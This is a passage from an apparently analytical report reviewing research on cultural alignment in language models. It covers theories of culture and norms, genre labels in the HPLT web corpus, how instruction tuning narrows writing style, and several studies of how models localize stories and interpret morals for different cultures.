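*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations stated in 57 papers on culture in NLP. These included covering few cultures (40 per cent of papers) and using a proxy for culture that was too coarse to capture differences within a group (28 per cent). Nationality was the proxy in 36 per cent of the papers. Zhou and colleagues think these limitations recur because the field has no theory of culture, and they adopt one from sociocultural linguistics, as Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall set it out in 2005.

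On this theory, people create identities as they interact. One person holds several identities at once, from a nationality to a stance in a single conversation, and each gets its meaning partly by contrast with others. Every description of an identity is partial. The link between a way of speaking and a social meaning is called indexicality. In the United States, for example, saying "pop" instead of "soda" marks a speaker as Midwestern.

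The habit of saying "pop" is a different kind of knowledge from the belief that Midwesterners say it, which people elsewhere may also hold. Several projects search the web for statements that a group holds a particular belief or follows a particular custom. Zhou and colleagues argue that these projects find only the second kind of knowledge, because people write such statements when they comment on a culture, perhaps after a culture shock. The projects therefore record the commentators' view of the world, which can also be out of date. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that grew out of the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

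Zhou and colleagues conclude that this method can learn only stereotypes, by which they mean forms that people explicitly discuss. A stereotype in this sense may be accurate, and they accept that the datasets have uses, but such data exclude anything that nobody comments on. The argument doesn't apply to text in which people simply act, such as a file of real refusals between colleagues. This distinction may help explain the disappointing filtering result, since the filter's tags favoured talk about culture over examples of it.

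Real conversation is hard to interpret because the same form can serve opposite purposes. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high-school students who used a "foreign speaker" style both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock people among their peers. A transcript without the setting wouldn't show which purpose the style served. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for data with more context, especially exchanges in which people enforce or dispute a norm, such as comment threads where votes show approval. One existing example of data with context is the STAC corpus, which stores players' conversation together with the state of their game.

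For products needed now, they propose aiming for localization instead of general cultural competence. Developers would name the application and its audience before deciding what to adapt. This is broader than templated localization, which only swaps in local names and foods. A recipe app might suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. In a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality, and adapting to a patient's supposed culture could stigmatise them. Starting from a specific application and audience makes the problem much more manageable, but it is less useful for a general assistant, which has no fixed audience and must work out the setting from each prompt.

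### Norms as precedent and approval

If context decides what a response means, one would like to know which parts of the context matter and how anyone learns them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer an answer. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They build their theory from three definitions:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as answering the telephone with "hello".
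- A sanction is anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a fine.
- A norm exists when a convention of sanctioning, shared widely enough to bind strangers, encourages one behaviour over another.

The last definition is narrower than the usual sense of "norm" because it leaves out the habits of a family or a pair of friends, which depend on the history of the relationship.

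The weight of precedent has a formal version. Let m be a person's memories, and let m_f be the same memories after someone has replaced a fraction f of the relevant records of action a with a different action a′. In simplified notation, a person is sensitive to convention in context c if

$$p(a'\mid o, c, m_f) < p(a'\mid o, c, m_{f'}) \quad \text{whenever } f < f'$$

How likely a person is to act in a given way depends on what they observe and on the precedents they remember, but only those from the same kind of context. If people said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello" in every greeting you remembered, you would probably start saying it too. A fine-tuning set works in a similar way, since the share of its examples that show a certain behaviour in a certain context acts as the precedent.

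Sanctions also teach people who are not their target. If you tell a friend that the president behaved appallingly, your friend learns something about how presidents should behave, even though the president never hears you. A model learns in a comparable way from the rejected response in a DPO pair, but the pair records only the verdict, not who disapproved, whom they disapproved of, or what role that person was in.

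Leibo and colleagues divide context into the situation, the roles and identities of the people in it, and the wider culture. A sequel, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), models a person as answering three questions in turn: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? A chatbot often can't answer the first question because it may have no information about who is writing or why. The 2024 paper attributes the bland, helpline-like tone of many chatbots to this missing context.

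The paper mainly proposes putting more context into the prompt rather than changing the model's weights. An example in the paper, taken from the philosopher Peter Railton, shows why this may not be enough.

 

Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, phones an old college friend without hesitating. Stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate to phone Kisho, whom she knew equally well, because she can't tell whether he would welcome an unexpected call or feel slighted if she didn't call. She knows the situation and both people's roles but not the norm, and a fuller description of her evening wouldn't supply it.

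The sequel helps to decide which norms belong in prompts and which in training. Explicit norms can be stated as rules in a prompt, such as "address the section chief by title". Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues hold that a network learns these in its weights from repeated, consistent examples, while explicit reminders remain useful for rare exceptions. How far to trail off in a refusal is probably an implicit norm. Orlowski and colleagues ask how a machine could learn what people themselves struggle to articulate. It can learn this from examples, without anyone articulating it, if the examples are consistent and their context is visible.

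To keep the mathematics simple, Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a culture and language would respond to customary situations in nearly the same way, apart from differences due to their individual memories. This assumption is a weak point for training, and it is close to the uniformity that Zhou and colleagues criticise. Precedent also does not show whether a norm is good, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions can stabilise harmful behaviour. They distrust the word "alignment" because they think societies hold together by managing disagreement, so aligning a model to one set of values may impose one group's values on another. They would let communities adapt copies of a shared base model, though they admit that an extremist forum could do so too.

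### The case for better data

Sahu and colleagues take the opposing view in *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. They argue that prompting and similar methods assume the model already has the relevant knowledge, and that no prompt can bring out knowledge that training never supplied.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A model may follow an unfamiliar rule that a user states in the prompt, and it may combine things it learned separately, such as how to apologise and who outranks whom. The claim is more convincing for implicit norms, which are hard to write into a prompt. Even for these, a low share of cultural examples in post-training data doesn't mean the behaviour was absent from the pretraining data. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining is lost in post-training, or how much cultural data alignment needs.

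Still, the critics of data give no reason to think a model could do without it. Their arguments apply to records stripped of context, and the remedy is records that include more of it. How much context it is feasible to record remains an open question.

### What each example would have to record

More examples can't make up for missing context. A training set might contain 100 Japanese refusals, half to superiors and half to friends, with 90 per cent of those to superiors and 30 per cent of those to friends being indirect. If the prompts don't include the reader's role, SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model is indirect 60 per cent of the time with everyone, which is too seldom for superiors and too often for friends. The average loss is then 0.673, whereas it could fall to 0.468 if the prompts included the role. Adding ten thousand unlabelled refusals in the same proportions would not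 lower the 0.673.

Between them, the accounts suggest six things to record. The table fills them in for the refusal email, with invented judges.

| To record | Entry for the refusal email |
|---|---|
| Situation | A supervisor proposes dinner this evening to discuss a work problem; the employee has other plans |
| Roles | A subordinate writes to a direct superior; the model drafts for the subordinate |
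| Genre | Japanese business email, in reply to a request |
| Purpose | To decline tonight, stay willing to help and keep the relationship good |
| Expected response | An apology, a reason without private detail and an offer of another time; a one-line refusal is the rejected response |
| Who says so | Five office workers in Osaka, 2026; four preferred this reply and one found it too stiff |

Cultural alignment also has to account for the model's own role, so copying what a person would say is not always right. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI-generated podcast in which a host builds rapport by mentioning films "your grandma might watch". The remark draws on shared family experience, which a human presenter would have but a model does not. Similarly, a model can mention a prior engagement when drafting an employee's email, but not when declining a request on its own behalf.

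Genre and purpose are easy to leave out of an example because they seem obvious to the person writing it, but users notice problems with them. The 81 people surveyed by Sahu and colleagues most wanted better cultural awareness in creative writing, translation, and emails and messages.

The expected response should usually be a range, since colleagues disagree and a single answer would hide that. The record should also name the rater, the source of the rules the rater applied, and the date, because norms change. Leibo et al. compare people who rate responses for AI companies to jurors, since a company may tell them to apply its rules and set aside their own preferences. A label from a Japanese rater may then reflect the company's idea of politeness.

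Only some of this information belongs in the prompt. The judges' names help a developer choose and weigh examples, but a user will never supply them. Users will often omit the roles and the purpose too, and if every training prompt stated them, the model might perform poorly without them. Some examples should show the supervisor's rank only through a title in the greeting, so that the model learns to find it there.

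## Genre in the training data

A person can label a few thousand fine-tuning examples by genre, but a pretraining corpus has billions of pages, so developers label those with a classifier, a smaller model that assigns labels automatically. HPLT, a European project that publishes web text in nearly 200 languages, uses a classifier that Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) built at the University of Turku. They describe it in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. They call their categories registers, using the word as corpus linguists do, to mean kinds of web text.

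### How the classifier sorts web pages

People labelled 72,504 web pages in 16 languages using 25 register labels, nine broad and 16 narrower. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues then ran the classifier on version 2 of the HPLT corpus (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025). The last column shows its results for English.

| Broad register | Narrower labels | Share of English data |
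|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article, research article, description of a thing or person, FAQ, legal terms | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News report, sports report, narrative blog | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell, editorial or news-and-opinion blog | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | None | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Review, opinion blog, religious blog or sermon, advice | 5.4% |
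| Machine-translated | None | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | Recipe | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | None | 0.5% |
| Spoken | Interview | 0.2% |
| Several broad registers | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

A page can have several labels. One Swedish page opens with a story about breakfast before a day of berry-picking and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs, so it is labeled both a narrative blog and a recipe. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of XLM-R Large, a multilingual model with 561 million weights. It reads the first 512 tokens of a page, gives each label a probability, and keeps every label whose probability is above a threshold (0.4 for English in HPLT).

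Henriksson and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The F1 score is calculated from the number of labels the classifier assigned correctly, the number it assigned wrongly and the number it missed. If the texts have 100 correct labels and the classifier finds 77 of them but adds 23 wrong ones, F1 is 77 per cent. The classifier's average F1 was also 77 per cent for the five languages in the training data (English, Finnish, Swedish, French and Turkish). The average falls to 71 per cent when every label counts equally, however rare it is.

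On 11 languages with no training pages, F1 averaged 66 per cent, ranging from 51 for Japanese to 82 for Urdu. Those two test sets contain only 100 and 160 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, anyone who relies on the labels to find Japanese genres should expect many errors. The Japanese score rises to 61 when the labels are limited to the nine broad registers.

The classifier is probably not the cause of the ceiling of about 77 to 80 per cent, since pairs of trained annotators agreed at a similar rate, 78 to 84 per cent in Finnish, French and Swedish. When Henriksson and colleagues removed the 24 per cent of pages with the most doubtful labels, F1 rose to about 90 per cent, which they take as evidence that many web pages have no clear register. The test is partly circular, though, because they counted a page as doubtful when its label clashed strongly with a classifier's predictions.

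### What the labels leave out

The 25 labels include none for letters, emails, folktales, proverbs, prayers or wedding speeches. A folktale would probably be labelled narrative, along with football reports. A Persian ghazal and a pop song would both be labelled lyrical. The scheme doesn't record what a community calls its own genres, or who is writing to whom.

This is partly because the scheme began with English. Its designers worked from pages that Google returned for very common English phrases, and annotators later adapted it to other languages. Almost all the training examples of spoken and lyrical text are still English, so the classifier was trained on few songs or speeches in other languages. Many letters and oral performances never reach the public web.

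Data cleaning removes more text. Burchell and colleagues dropped every document shorter than 500 characters from the cleaned version of their corpus, which would exclude most proverbs, greetings and short poems that have their own page. They also set their text extractor to skip comments, where Zhou and colleagues hoped to find people enforcing and disputing norms.

In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier and labelled text in 104 languages by genre. News reports tend to be the most common genre, though sales copy is often at least as common in the larger European languages. In up to 25 of the smaller datasets, many of them for African languages, biblical websites supply more than half the documents. A model could learn fluent grammar from such a dataset but get hardly any examples of how speakers write to a colleague or tell a joke.

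### Training on one register at a time

Register labels let researchers test what each kind of text contributes. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model from scratch on each of 12 kinds of English text in HPLT v2, and others on mixtures. Every model had 1.71 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with text repeated where a register was too small. Each model's score is its average over nine standard benchmarks, mostly of science, general knowledge and common sense.

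| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mixture: how-to, descriptions, opinion, and pages labelled both how-to and informational | 47.5 |
| The same mixture plus narrative | 47.2 |
| The same mixture without opinion | 46.6 |
| FineWeb (for comparison) | 46.6 |
| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5 |
| HPLT v2, all registers | 45.7 |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 |
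| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News report | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine-translated | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 |

Of the single registers, only the hybrid pages that combine instruction with information beat the full mix. The best mixture took a quarter of its text from each of four sources. Surprisingly, opinion was a useful ingredient and news a poor one. Adding forum discussion to the five-part mixture lowered its score from 47.2 to 46.4, but it also left less room for the other registers.

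Myntti and colleagues describe the gains from mixing as major. The best mixture beat unfiltered text by 1.8 points. Each dataset had only one training run, so I would not read much into the order of the top few rows. The gap of more than nine points between descriptions and song lyrics is much harder to attribute to chance.

Different registers also helped with different tests. Models trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. Models trained on how-to text were strong on physical reasoning but among the worst on general knowledge. Of the nine tests, the social one is the closest to this report's topic, and scores on it rose by at most about three points during training.

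None of the nine benchmarks tests culture, and Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that none tests poetry. The last-place result for lyrical text therefore shows only that training on lyrics prepares a model poorly for these benchmarks. They did not test whether the model trained on lyrics writes better verse, whether the model trained on interviews handles conversation better, or whether any of the results hold outside English. A developer who discarded lyrics, interviews and forum threads because of this table might gain a point on science questions but lose much of the training text in which people address one another.

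### How instruction tuning narrows style

A model may be pretrained on a genre and still write it badly after post-training. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

The researchers took 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text and had it write 500 more in the same style, then compared the result with the next 500 words of the original. After they removed texts that any model had refused to continue or cut short, 8,290 remained. They compared the writing on 66 features identified by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as passives, hedges and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development").

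The base versions of Llama 3, which had no instruction tuning, used these features at close to human rates, but the instruction-tuned versions, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, Bryan dances…") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and used "tapestry" in 23 per cent of its outputs. Both words are normal in a novel but odd in a news report. Reinhart and colleagues therefore describe the problem as one of genre, because people also use such words but avoid them in texts where they don't belong.

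The Llama comparison is good evidence that post-training causes much of the shift. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because developers don't publish enough detail. The task may also favour base models, since pretraining teaches models to continue a text.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations of models on English news and finds that the newer, instruction-tuned generation has less varied syntax and especially vocabulary. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated particular people's reviews, but each model's reviews still formed a recognisable cluster, so asking for a style in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough.

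### Fine-tuning on the prose of 1914

Further fine-tuning might give a model a way of writing that it has lost or never had. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this with English prose from 1905 to 1914. A period style is broader than a genre, but the same question applies, and plenty of authentic text exists for comparison.

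They compared three methods. They prompted GPT-4o with one or 20 passages from the period, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations, and pretrained GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million weights, only on books from 1880 to 1914. Another model, trained to estimate when a text was published, then dated the continuations. The researchers compared these dates with the dates it gave to real passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

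$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

P(t) is the share of real passages that the judge assigns to year t, Q(t) is the same share for a model's continuations, and M(t) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical.

Prompting failed with both one example (a divergence of 0.310) and 20 (0.350), and most of GPT-4o's prose looked as if it came from the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning solved the problem as measured by divergence, which was 0.002 for the fine-tuned model and 0.006 for GPT-1914.

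Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time than they do now. One, for example, attributed beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency disease, to a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about 200 of these pairs at a time and held out the rest for testing. The total cost was $29.50. Expert readers then saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real period source.

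| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped, but when readers chose between the real text and the fine-tuned model's, they chose the real one 65 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would have brought this down to 50. I suspect the fine-tuned model had learned how people wrote in 1914 better than it had learned what they believed. A model fine-tuned on letters from a living community could fail in the same way, by putting the right opening and closing formulas around advice that nobody there would give.

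Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a convincing imitation may require pretraining on period text. That may be right, but they did not test GPT-1914 with human readers, so its advantage with those readers is an inference. Its prose is also less coherent than GPT-4o's. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* adds that such models reflect the archives that survive, which depend on who could write and what others kept. A model pretrained only on a community's written texts would have a similar limitation if much of the community's culture is oral.

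The study suggests that a few hundred good examples can change a model's style at very little cost, and that an automatic judge may approve the result too soon. It doesn't cover poetry, personal letters or oral forms as separate genres.

### One request, three condolence messages

Condolence messages are hard for a model with a noun-heavy, impersonal style, because in English they almost always need "I" and "you". *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that English essays written with a model had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves.

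Suppose a user types: "Anna Berg's father, Peter, died on Sunday. He taught me to drive, and I can bring her supper on Thursday. Write her a short message from me." The table shows three fine-tuning records made from this request. The example uses two invented towns with invented customs. In Town A, friends name the dead person and recall something about them, while in Town B they avoid the name for the first weeks after a death and offer practical help.

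| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Condolence note | Condolence note | Formal condolence letter |
| Relationship | Close friend | Close friend | Employee to manager |
| Community | Town A | Town B | Town A |
| Better response | "Dear Anna, I'm so sorry about Peter. He taught me to drive, and I won't forget it." | "Dear Anna, I'm so sorry. I'll bring supper on Thursday, and you needn't answer the door." | "Dear Ms Berg, Please accept my sincere condolences on the death of your father, who taught me to drive." |
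| Worse response | The better response from record 2 | The better response from record 1 | The better response from record 1 |
| Reason | Leaving out his name seems cold | Naming him is painful so soon | First names are too familiar |

The request includes the memory and the offer of supper, so the model doesn't have to invent a shared past or make a promise on the user's behalf. The 25 register labels would not distinguish between these messages. All three messages are too short to have been kept in the cleaned HPLT v2 corpus.

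Records 1 and 2 contain the same request and the same two responses, ranked in opposite order. If the prompt doesn't name the town, they cause the same problem as the unlabelled refusals to superiors and friends. With equal numbers of each record, the average DPO loss starts at its minimum, so the model learns nothing about which message to prefer. If Town A supplied four-fifths of the records, the model would shift towards naming the dead in messages to everyone, including mourners in Town B.

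## Genre in what models write

The condolence notes for Town A and Town B differ both in wording and in what the writer does for the mourner. A model given only a country's name may change much less. It can give a story's characters local names and food but keep the same plot, conflict and lesson.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) call this templated localization in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They contrast it with holistic localization, in which the plot, setting, themes and values also vary. Their example is a children's story about honesty. In the templated version, Mark in Chicago and Biren in Bangalore both go back to a shop to return extra change, Mark after baseball practice and Biren after cricket. In the holistic version, Mark returns a five-dollar bill in Pittsburgh, while Biren is a tired driver in Mumbai who turns round in traffic to return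 a passenger's bag. The distinction is a matter of degree, because even in the holistic version both men return something that isn't theirs.

### Taking out the local words

Bhatt and colleagues asked five models to write stories in English for children of 193 nationalities, on 125 topics such as corruption and recognition. Five stories per prompt gave 120,625 stories from each model.

1. Score each word by how strongly it goes with each nationality.
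2. Train a classifier to identify the nationality from the full story.
3. Mask the highest-scoring words for each nationality, a little more of the vocabulary at a time, until the classifier does no better than guessing. The masked words are the "cultural markers".
4. Measure how similar the remaining texts are across nationalities.

The score is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(w,c)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}}{-\log p(w,c)}$$

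For a word drawn at random from all the stories, p(w,c) is the probability that it is w and comes from a story for nationality c, p(w) is the probability that it is w, and p(c) is the probability that it comes from a story for c. The score is 0 if the word is equally common for every nationality and rises towards 1 the closer the word and nationality come to occurring only together.

Here are two invented stories:

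- For a Norwegian child: "Nora took bread to the harbour. An old man was hungry. Nora gave him half and they smiled."
- For a Kenyan child: "Wanjiru took chapati to the market. An old man was hungry. Wanjiru gave him half and they smiled."

Each story has 18 words, so p(c) is 0.5. "Nora" makes up 2 of the 36 words, both in the Norwegian story, and scores log 2 / log 18 = 0.24. "Bread" occurs once and scores log 2 / log 36 = 0.19. "Took" occurs once in each story and scores 0. The Norwegian markers are therefore "Nora", "bread" and "harbour", and the Kenyan ones are "Wanjiru", "chapati" and "market". Each set is 3 of the 20 distinct words, or 15 per cent.

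One similarity measure in the study is the number of four-word sequences that two stories share, divided by the number that occur in either. Each invented story has 15 sequences, counting across full stops. The stories share 5 of the 25 sequences that occur in either, so their similarity is 0.2. With the markers masked, the texts are identical and the similarity is 1.

The last three columns of the results table give the average similarity, as a percentage, between stories on the same topic for different nationalities.

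| Model | Vocabulary masked | Original stories | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99 | 3.76 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 1.61 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18 | 2.82 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

For GPT-4o Mini, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.968 on the full stories to about 0.005, or chance level, without the markers. The phrase "There lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared for all 193 nationalities, and "loved to play", followed by a sport, appeared for 58.

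Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly put local words into a shared template. There is good evidence that local words mainly identify the country, but the evidence for a shared template is weaker. Even after masking, two stories had only 1 to 4 per cent of their four-word sequences in common, which is enough to show stock phrases but not a common text.

The classifier's results may also overstate how similar the stories are. It was trained on unmasked stories, where names often reveal the nationality, so it may not have learned subtler differences. A stricter test would retrain it on masked stories. Masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than those for different nationalities (2.47 against 2.06 per cent for GPT-4o Mini), so some national signal remained, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

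The comparison with random words probably exaggerates the contrast. Masking random words cut the similarity between nationalities by 40 to 57 per cent but didn't reduce it within a nationality. This pattern suggests that each nationality had its own random list of words to mask. If "walked" is masked in the Peruvian stories but not in the Polish ones, a phrase containing "walked" that appears in both no longer matches.

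### What a word-level method can miss

If the Kenyan story ended with "quarrelled" instead of "smiled", the gift would give offence, and the plot and lesson would be different. In a collection of only two stories, each word would appear in only one country's story, so the method would mask both as markers and the texts would again be identical. In a large collection, "quarrelled" would probably not be masked, but 14 of 16 sequences would still match.

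The opposite error is just as easy to produce. "A hungry pensioner met Nora by the water, and she split her loaf with him" has the same plot as the Norwegian story but shares no four-word sequence with it.

The study also has no human baseline. Many children's stories written by people begin with a boy who lived somewhere, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the genre may affect how uniform the stories are. A comparison with published children's books from even ten countries would help show how much of the similarity comes from the models.

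Bhatt and colleagues also checked the markers against a list of national stereotypes and report that markers for 19 countries were offensive on average. Those averages cover only the markers that appear on the list. For GPT-4o Mini, at most 2 per cent of a country's markers did, so a single word, such as "violent" for Syria, can determine a country's score.

### One plot for 236 countries

Reading the stories is a better way to study plot. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) used gpt-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. It prompted the model for a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on.

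In the typical American story, a woman returns from a stressful job in the city to her home town, where a developer wants to demolish the old buildings or people have lost touch with their history. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. In the Norwegian stories, a girl often meets forest spirits who warn her of a threat to the village, and she then organises the villagers. In one story for Ghana, the young are absorbed in their phones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them the traditional dances. Some Indian protagonists instead want to leave home for an education, though many come back. Across the collection, romance is almost absent and real conflicts are toned down.

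A measure based on four-word sequences can't detect this kind of sameness, and the examples are persuasive. But they come from one model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers read closely only the stories for selected countries, relying on word frequencies for an overview of the rest. The prompt may also have encouraged the result, because it gave a nationality but no genre, and a model asked for "a Norwegian story" could reasonably make Norwegian heritage the subject. A request for a Norwegian crime story might have produced a different plot. Rettberg and Wigers also note that Hallmark films, a line of American television movies, were already very uniform before AI.

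Naming a tradition in the prompt might help models write in its genre. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 short texts in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic, which performers in Rajasthan sing beside a painted scroll; classical Tamil Sangam poetry, which has separate conventions for love and war; and Bengali folk tales. Rathore converted these texts and 42 authentic passages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and compared them by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. On average, the outputs were closer to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models did respond to the tradition's name.

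Rathore also found similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between a model's outputs for different traditions and calls this partial homogenisation. Supporting that conclusion requires a figure for how similar the authentic traditions are to one another on the same scale, but Rathore gives only a plot. The similarities are also between averages of several texts, which tend to resemble each other more than single texts do. The bigger problem for genre is that embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so a prose summary of a Sangam poem could score well.

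Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the similarity to the authentic passages by 0.11 to 0.27. The drop may come from the measurement rather than the prompt language, as Rathore acknowledges, because the authentic passages were English translations and the embedding model learned mainly from English.

### What local readers object to

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) began with focus groups and surveys in which 24 people in India commented on GPT-4 stories set in their own regions. The researchers derived seven kinds of misrepresentation from the comments: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors.

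Several of these concern events as well as vocabulary. One story had stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where serving meat would offend visitors. In another, a whole city was excited about one family's wedding. A third used the general Indian word *rangoli* for the wedding decorations that people in Kolkata call *alpana*. One participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India."

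In the main study, 108 native speakers from 71 places in India each read five stories set in the place they knew best, in English or an Indian language, and marked the problems. Six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the stories. A "cultural item" in the table is a word for something such as a local food, garment or ritual.

| Model | Problems per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
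|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest problems per story, but it also included the fewest cultural items. Training a model only to avoid marked errors might lead it to leave out local detail.

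Bhagat and colleagues found at least one problem in 88 per cent of the 540 stories. That figure overstates the cultural failures because it includes errors in spelling, grammar and logic. Linguistic errors were the largest category in the Indian-language stories, and outright cultural inaccuracies averaged 0.8 per story in English. Each story had only one annotator, whose task was to find problems, and the study included no human-written stories for comparison. The differences between models and places are more informative. For every model except Aya, stories set in small towns and villages had more problems than those set in big cities.

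When Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked problems into direct questions, the models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages. The researchers infer that the models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it in a story. That seems right, although a direct question, unlike a story prompt, points to the relevant fact. The Japanese refusal email showed the same gap between knowing and applying. This gap suggests that training on good stories in which wedding customs appear at the right moment would help more than training on a list of facts about them.

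### The lesson of a story

Readers can also draw different lessons from the same story. Some readers of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper conclude that hard work pays off, and others that those who have food should share it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested whether models reproduce such differences when they interpret stories rather than write them.

One study used plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated every summary into 14 languages. Three people per story and language, 588 in all, wrote a short moral. Seven models did the same task while playing a native speaker from the relevant country. Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to the human morals than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. But for nearly all the models, the morals varied less from language to language than people's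 did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals.

Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but most of the variety in their human data was individual. Morals by two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each model was effectively one author answering 14 times, so some loss of variety was to be expected whatever the model had learned about culture. The experiment can't separate this effect from cultural flattening because it collected only one moral per story and language from each model.

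In a survey with over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred human morals from their own region to human morals from elsewhere. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, perhaps because GPT-4o's were more polished. If a developer used these kinds of choices as DPO pairs, training would push the model towards GPT-4o's uniform morals, even though every label came from a local reader.

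### Essays and emails

A model's suggestions can change what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment, separate from the one in *Fluent but Foreign*, with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to 65 of the participants whenever they paused.

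Some of the content changed when participants had suggestions. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

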